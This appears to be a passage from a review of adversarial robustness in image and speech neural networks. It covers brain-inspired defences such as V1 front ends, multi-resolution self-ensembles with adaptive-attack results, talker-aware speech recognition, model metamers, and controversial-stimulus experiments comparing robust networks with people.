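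The benefits also vary with the type of damage. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* found that adding a V1 front end to a network trained on blurred photographs did not significantly change how well it recognised filtered ones. In *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex*, however, image noise affected a detailed simulation of V1 much less than it affected convolutional networks. The researchers suggest that this is largely because each simulated neuron has 278 inputs on average, many more than a unit in a convolutional network, so random errors in single pixels tend to cancel. This averaging should do little against a computed perturbation, because its many small changes all push the answer in the same direction.

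### Several resolutions at once

The eye makes small involuntary jumps and sees less detail away from the centre of gaze, so the brain receives a stream of slightly different views. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, suggested that this might help make people robust, and built a network that classifies several versions of an image together. The network receives a 32-by-32-pixel photograph at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, with random shifts, noise and small changes in contrast and colour.

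Their second idea, which isn't based on the eye, uses the network's middle layers. They noticed that when an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, the activity in the middle layers still looks mostly like that for a dog. They trained a classifier on each of these layers and combined the results with a rule called CrossMax. It adjusts the scores so that no layer or class dominates, then uses only one score for each class, such as the third-highest, so that one badly fooled layer can't determine the answer.

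Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that the network resisted AutoAttack on about 72% of CIFAR-10 images and 48% of images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The perturbations could change each pixel by up to eight steps. They did not use adversarial training.

The design also makes an attacker's gradients unreliable. The layer that supplies the third-highest score can change whenever the image changes, and the random shifts and noise differ each time the network runs. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested the original attack by altering the network so that every image had an error nearby. The attack found only 60% of these errors.

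They then computed perturbations on a copy of the network that averaged the layers' scores, and used them to attack the version with CrossMax. They also averaged the gradient over many random versions of each image. The table shows the percentage of images the defended network still classified correctly as the attack improved.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
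| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| 500 gradient steps on the defended network | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations from the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients also averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

An adversarially trained network that ranks only 33rd on RobustBench has about the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (88.3%) and is still 60.0% accurate under AutoAttack at the same perturbation size. An adaptive attack might lower the 60.0% somewhat, but adversarial training doesn't depend on hiding the gradient.

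An earlier version of the evaluation had reported almost no robustness. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced this to a programming mistake. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and its limit of eight steps was applied relative to the previous round's output instead of the original image, so a pixel could end up 160 steps from its original value. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, and the table gives their corrected results. They tested 100 images from each collection with a network trained from the public code. Fort reports preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence, so the defence has some effect, though much less than he and Lakshminarayanan first claimed.

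The episode also counts against their broader hypothesis that a network will be robust if attacks on it produce changes people can interpret. Many perturbations of this network look like their target class, yet small ones still make it misclassify most of the time.

Fort argues that some of these successful attacks shouldn't count as mistakes by the network. He showed a lecture audience an attacked picture of a house that the network classified as a road, and one of the sea that it classified as a mountain. When he offered a few labels, most of the audience chose the same ones as the network. If people see a road, the label "house" is no longer a good standard for judging the network, a problem Elsayed and colleagues had also raised. But two pictures can't show how often this happens, and the choice of labels can strongly affect what people say they see.

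### Recurrence and a simulated cochlea

The brain also sends signals from later stages of vision back to earlier ones, which may help people correct a first impression. A recurrent network imitates this to some extent by passing its activity through the same stage more than once. Dapello and colleagues tested a recurrent network, CORnet-S. Without the V1 front end, changes of up to one brightness step reduced its accuracy almost to chance, as they did for the non-recurrent networks.

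This is only one network, and its loops are much simpler than the brain's feedback. Still, there is no obvious reason why recurrence alone would protect a network. If a loop runs a fixed number of times, an attacker can treat it as a longer series of layers and compute the gradient through all of them.

The nearest equivalent of a V1 front end for sound is a simulated cochlea, like the first stage of Griffith and colleagues' network. One accurate enough to discard everything the ear can't detect might block perturbations that attackers hide under louder speech. Attackers would then have to use sounds that a person could hear, if only as a faint hiss.

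That benefit is an inference. Splitting sound into 40 frequency bands doesn't remove everything people miss, and an attacker could compute gradients through the simulation, as Dapello and colleagues did through their model of V1.

### Learning voices and words together

People understand a familiar voice better in noise, yet engineers usually train speech recognisers to ignore who is speaking. In *Incorporating Talker Identity Aids With Improving Speech Recognition in Adversarial Environments*, Alavilli, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) trained a network to transcribe speech letter by letter and identify which of 200 people was speaking. The network combined the internal activity of the speech recogniser Whisper base with that of a program for recognising voices.

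They mixed 1,000 recordings with the babble of eight talkers and measured the character error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added characters as the WER counts words. Whisper did better than the joint network on clean speech, but its errors rose faster once the SNR fell to about 5 dB. At −10 dB its error rate was about 300%, compared with 100% for the joint network. An empty transcript would also score 100%, so neither network's transcripts were likely to be of much use. Much of Whisper's error rate must have come from added text.

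Part of the improvement came from writing letters instead of larger pieces of words. A version of Whisper retrained to write letters, without the voice information, did better than the original at low SNRs but worse than the joint network. The joint network's advantage over this retrained version is the best evidence that information about voices helps. The joint network also did better than Whisper on severely distorted speech, including recordings that keep only the changing loudness of one or four frequency bands. Whisper was slightly better with 16 or 64 bands.

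The "adversarial environments" in the title are babble and distortion, and Alavilli and colleagues didn't test computed perturbations. They also didn't give the network a sample of the target's voice, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether learning voices helps a recogniser choose between two talkers.

### Attention as a defence

Selective attention suppresses a distractor by using the ways it differs from the target, such as pitch, location or timing. A computed perturbation need not differ from the target in any of these ways. An attacker can concentrate most of the perturbation's energy at the frequencies of the target's voice and make it start and stop with the target's syllables. If the attacker adds it directly to a recording, it also has the same apparent location as the voice. The grouping cues and the gains would then tend not to suppress it.

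The invented example used earlier to explain feature gains gives a rough idea of how much protection attention might offer. The features in that example have gains of 0.98, 0.12 and 0.55. Suppose a perturbation changes the activity of each by the same amount, δ, and that every change favours the wrong word equally. Without gains, the total effect is 3δ. With them it is

0.98δ + 0.12δ + 0.55δ = 1.65δ

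The attacker could make up for the difference with a perturbation about 1.8 times as large, an increase of 5 dB. This would be a modest defence, because under the linear account a computed perturbation of speech had an advantage of 25 dB or more over random noise. An attacker who knew the gains could do better by concentrating on the features that attention leaves almost unchanged. Normalisation after the gains could raise or lower the 5 dB figure.

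This reasoning is an inference, since neither Griffith and colleagues nor Lindsay and Miller tested their gains against computed perturbations. For a direct test, researchers could train one speech network with gains and another without, choose recordings that both recognise equally well, and compute a new perturbation for each network. If attention protects a network, the one with gains should withstand larger perturbations. The attacker should be able to alter the cue in only some trials, because a perturbed cue could make the gains weaken the target relative to other sounds.

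Attention might help more when the disturbance forms a separate source. A perturbation played from a loudspeaker across the room has its own location, and a conspicuous sticker in a photograph has its own outline. A network could learn to suppress either, though an attacker could adapt to that.

### Model metamers

Networks that resist perturbations are more like brains in some respects. Dapello and colleagues found that the adversarially trained networks they examined predicted V1 responses better than any of the ordinary ones. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* also reports a closer match between robust networks and V1. Perturbations computed on robust networks affect people more strongly than those computed on ordinary networks. These findings do not establish that robust networks recognise the same things as people.

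One way to find out is to look at what a network ignores. Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same colour because the eye responds to them identically, and vision scientists call such lights metamers. A model metamer applies the idea to a network. Researchers record a layer's activity when the network receives a natural image or sound, start again from random noise, and use gradients to adjust the noise until the layer's activity nearly matches:

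minimise over x′: the difference between f(x′) and f(x)

Here x is the natural input, x′ is the metamer and f is the activity of the chosen layer. Later layers receive almost the same numbers for x and x′, so the network gives the same answer. If the network is insensitive to the same differences as people are, people should also recognise the metamer.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, found that people often couldn't recognise metamers made from the later stages of image and sound networks. Metamers can therefore show that a network is insensitive to changes that make an image or sound unrecognisable to people, whereas adversarial examples show that it responds to changes people overlook.

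Robustness was a poor predictor of this second failing. Feather and colleagues compared two modified versions of AlexNet. One had the V1 front end, and the other smoothed its activity before reducing the resolution, which prevents fine detail from turning into false patterns. Both resisted computed perturbations better than the standard AlexNet, and about as well as each other, but people recognised the smoothed version's metamers much more easily than those of the V1 version.

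### Images on which robust networks disagree

Controversial stimuli test for differences more directly, because researchers build each image to make two networks confidently give different answers and then ask people what they see. In a 2020 experiment with handwritten digits and small photographs, Tal Golan and colleagues found that people's answers tended to match those of an adversarially trained network rather than an ordinary one. When both networks were robust, the images were often unrecognisable, so people's answers were harder to interpret.

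Reznik and colleagues avoided this by searching only among images from BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet photographs. They used the four adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies range from 42.2% to 62.3%. For each pair, they chose two classes, such as "lion" and "race car", and looked for an image that minimised

−log P₁(A | image) − log P₂(B | image)

so that the first network would be confident of class A and the second of class B. The search adjusted 130 numbers that control the generator, tried 22 candidates at a time and moved towards the better ones. It used no gradients, so gradient masking couldn't affect it.

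The researchers ran 2,688 searches across eight classes and six pairs of networks, plus extra ones where too few images qualified. They kept the three most controversial images for each combination of classes and networks, for a total of 1,008. Sixty people each classified 168 of them with no time limit, so every image had ten judgements. People chose between the two networks' answers and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

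| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---:|
| Each network with people, on images built against it | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| One person with the majority of the others, on the same images | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| Each network with people, on images built against the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks with individual people | 67.3% |
| The 17 networks with each other | 67.2% |
| Individual people with each other | 81.3% |

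The individual figures in the first row were 51.3% for ResNet-101, 50.8% for ConvNeXt-L, 49.3% for Swin-L and 48.6% for ViT-B, where guessing would give 50%. Ambiguity alone doesn't explain these figures, because even when all ten people chose the same answer, the networks agreed with them on only 45.3% to 54.5% of the images. When people said they were certain, the range was 48.0% to 52.6%.

The two networks in each pair gave opposite answers, so every human answer matched exactly one of them, and the average across the four networks had to be near 50%. The matches could still have been divided unevenly within a pair. A network that classified images as people do would have matched most of the human answers. Reznik and colleagues tested this by generating simulated human answers from each network's own predictions, and that network then scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. In the real experiment,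 neither network in any pair matched people significantly more often than the other.

When the researchers took confidence into account, they found a weak correspondence for the two convolutional networks. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, ConvNeXt-L scored 0.148 and ResNet-101 scored 0.102. The two transformers didn't score reliably above zero.

This is a severe test because it searches for each network's worst disagreements. Two classifiers might agree on nearly every photograph in a collection and still draw the boundary between lions and race cars differently for images unlike any in the collection. Testing more photographs would probably miss those differences. Adversarial training doesn't correct them either, because it only requires a network to keep the same answer within a small distance of each training image, here 4/255 per pixel.

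Because of the same selection, the scores can't be used to estimate how often the networks disagree with people in daily use. The researchers kept the most extreme results of thousands of searches, and the images came from a generator. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, these networks choose the right label out of 1,000 for 71% to 80% of images. The experiment also gave people a choice of only two labels, which might not include the one they would have used.

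People did not face an equivalent attack, and individuals may make errors that others don't. The comparison with the 17 further networks is fairer because the researchers did not use those networks or the participants to make the images. These networks still agreed with people 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with each other (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0).

Some of that gap may also come from how the images were selected. Every image on which people agreed had misled at least one of the four original networks, and the 17 others have similar designs and training. If they share some of the same errors, the selection put them at a disadvantage that people didn't have. This is an inference, and measuring the effect would require images chosen without using robust networks.

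The more robust of the 17 networks didn't agree with people significantly more often, and neither did the larger or more accurate ones. Reznik and colleagues suggest trying generative classifiers, which learn what images of each class look like, not just how to tell the classes apart. Such classifiers predicted people's answers better in the 2020 experiment. More recent ones, built from text-to-image programs, rely more on shape than on texture and make errors much like people's. Researchers don't yet know whether these classifiers' category boundaries match people's on images as varied as those in ImageNet.
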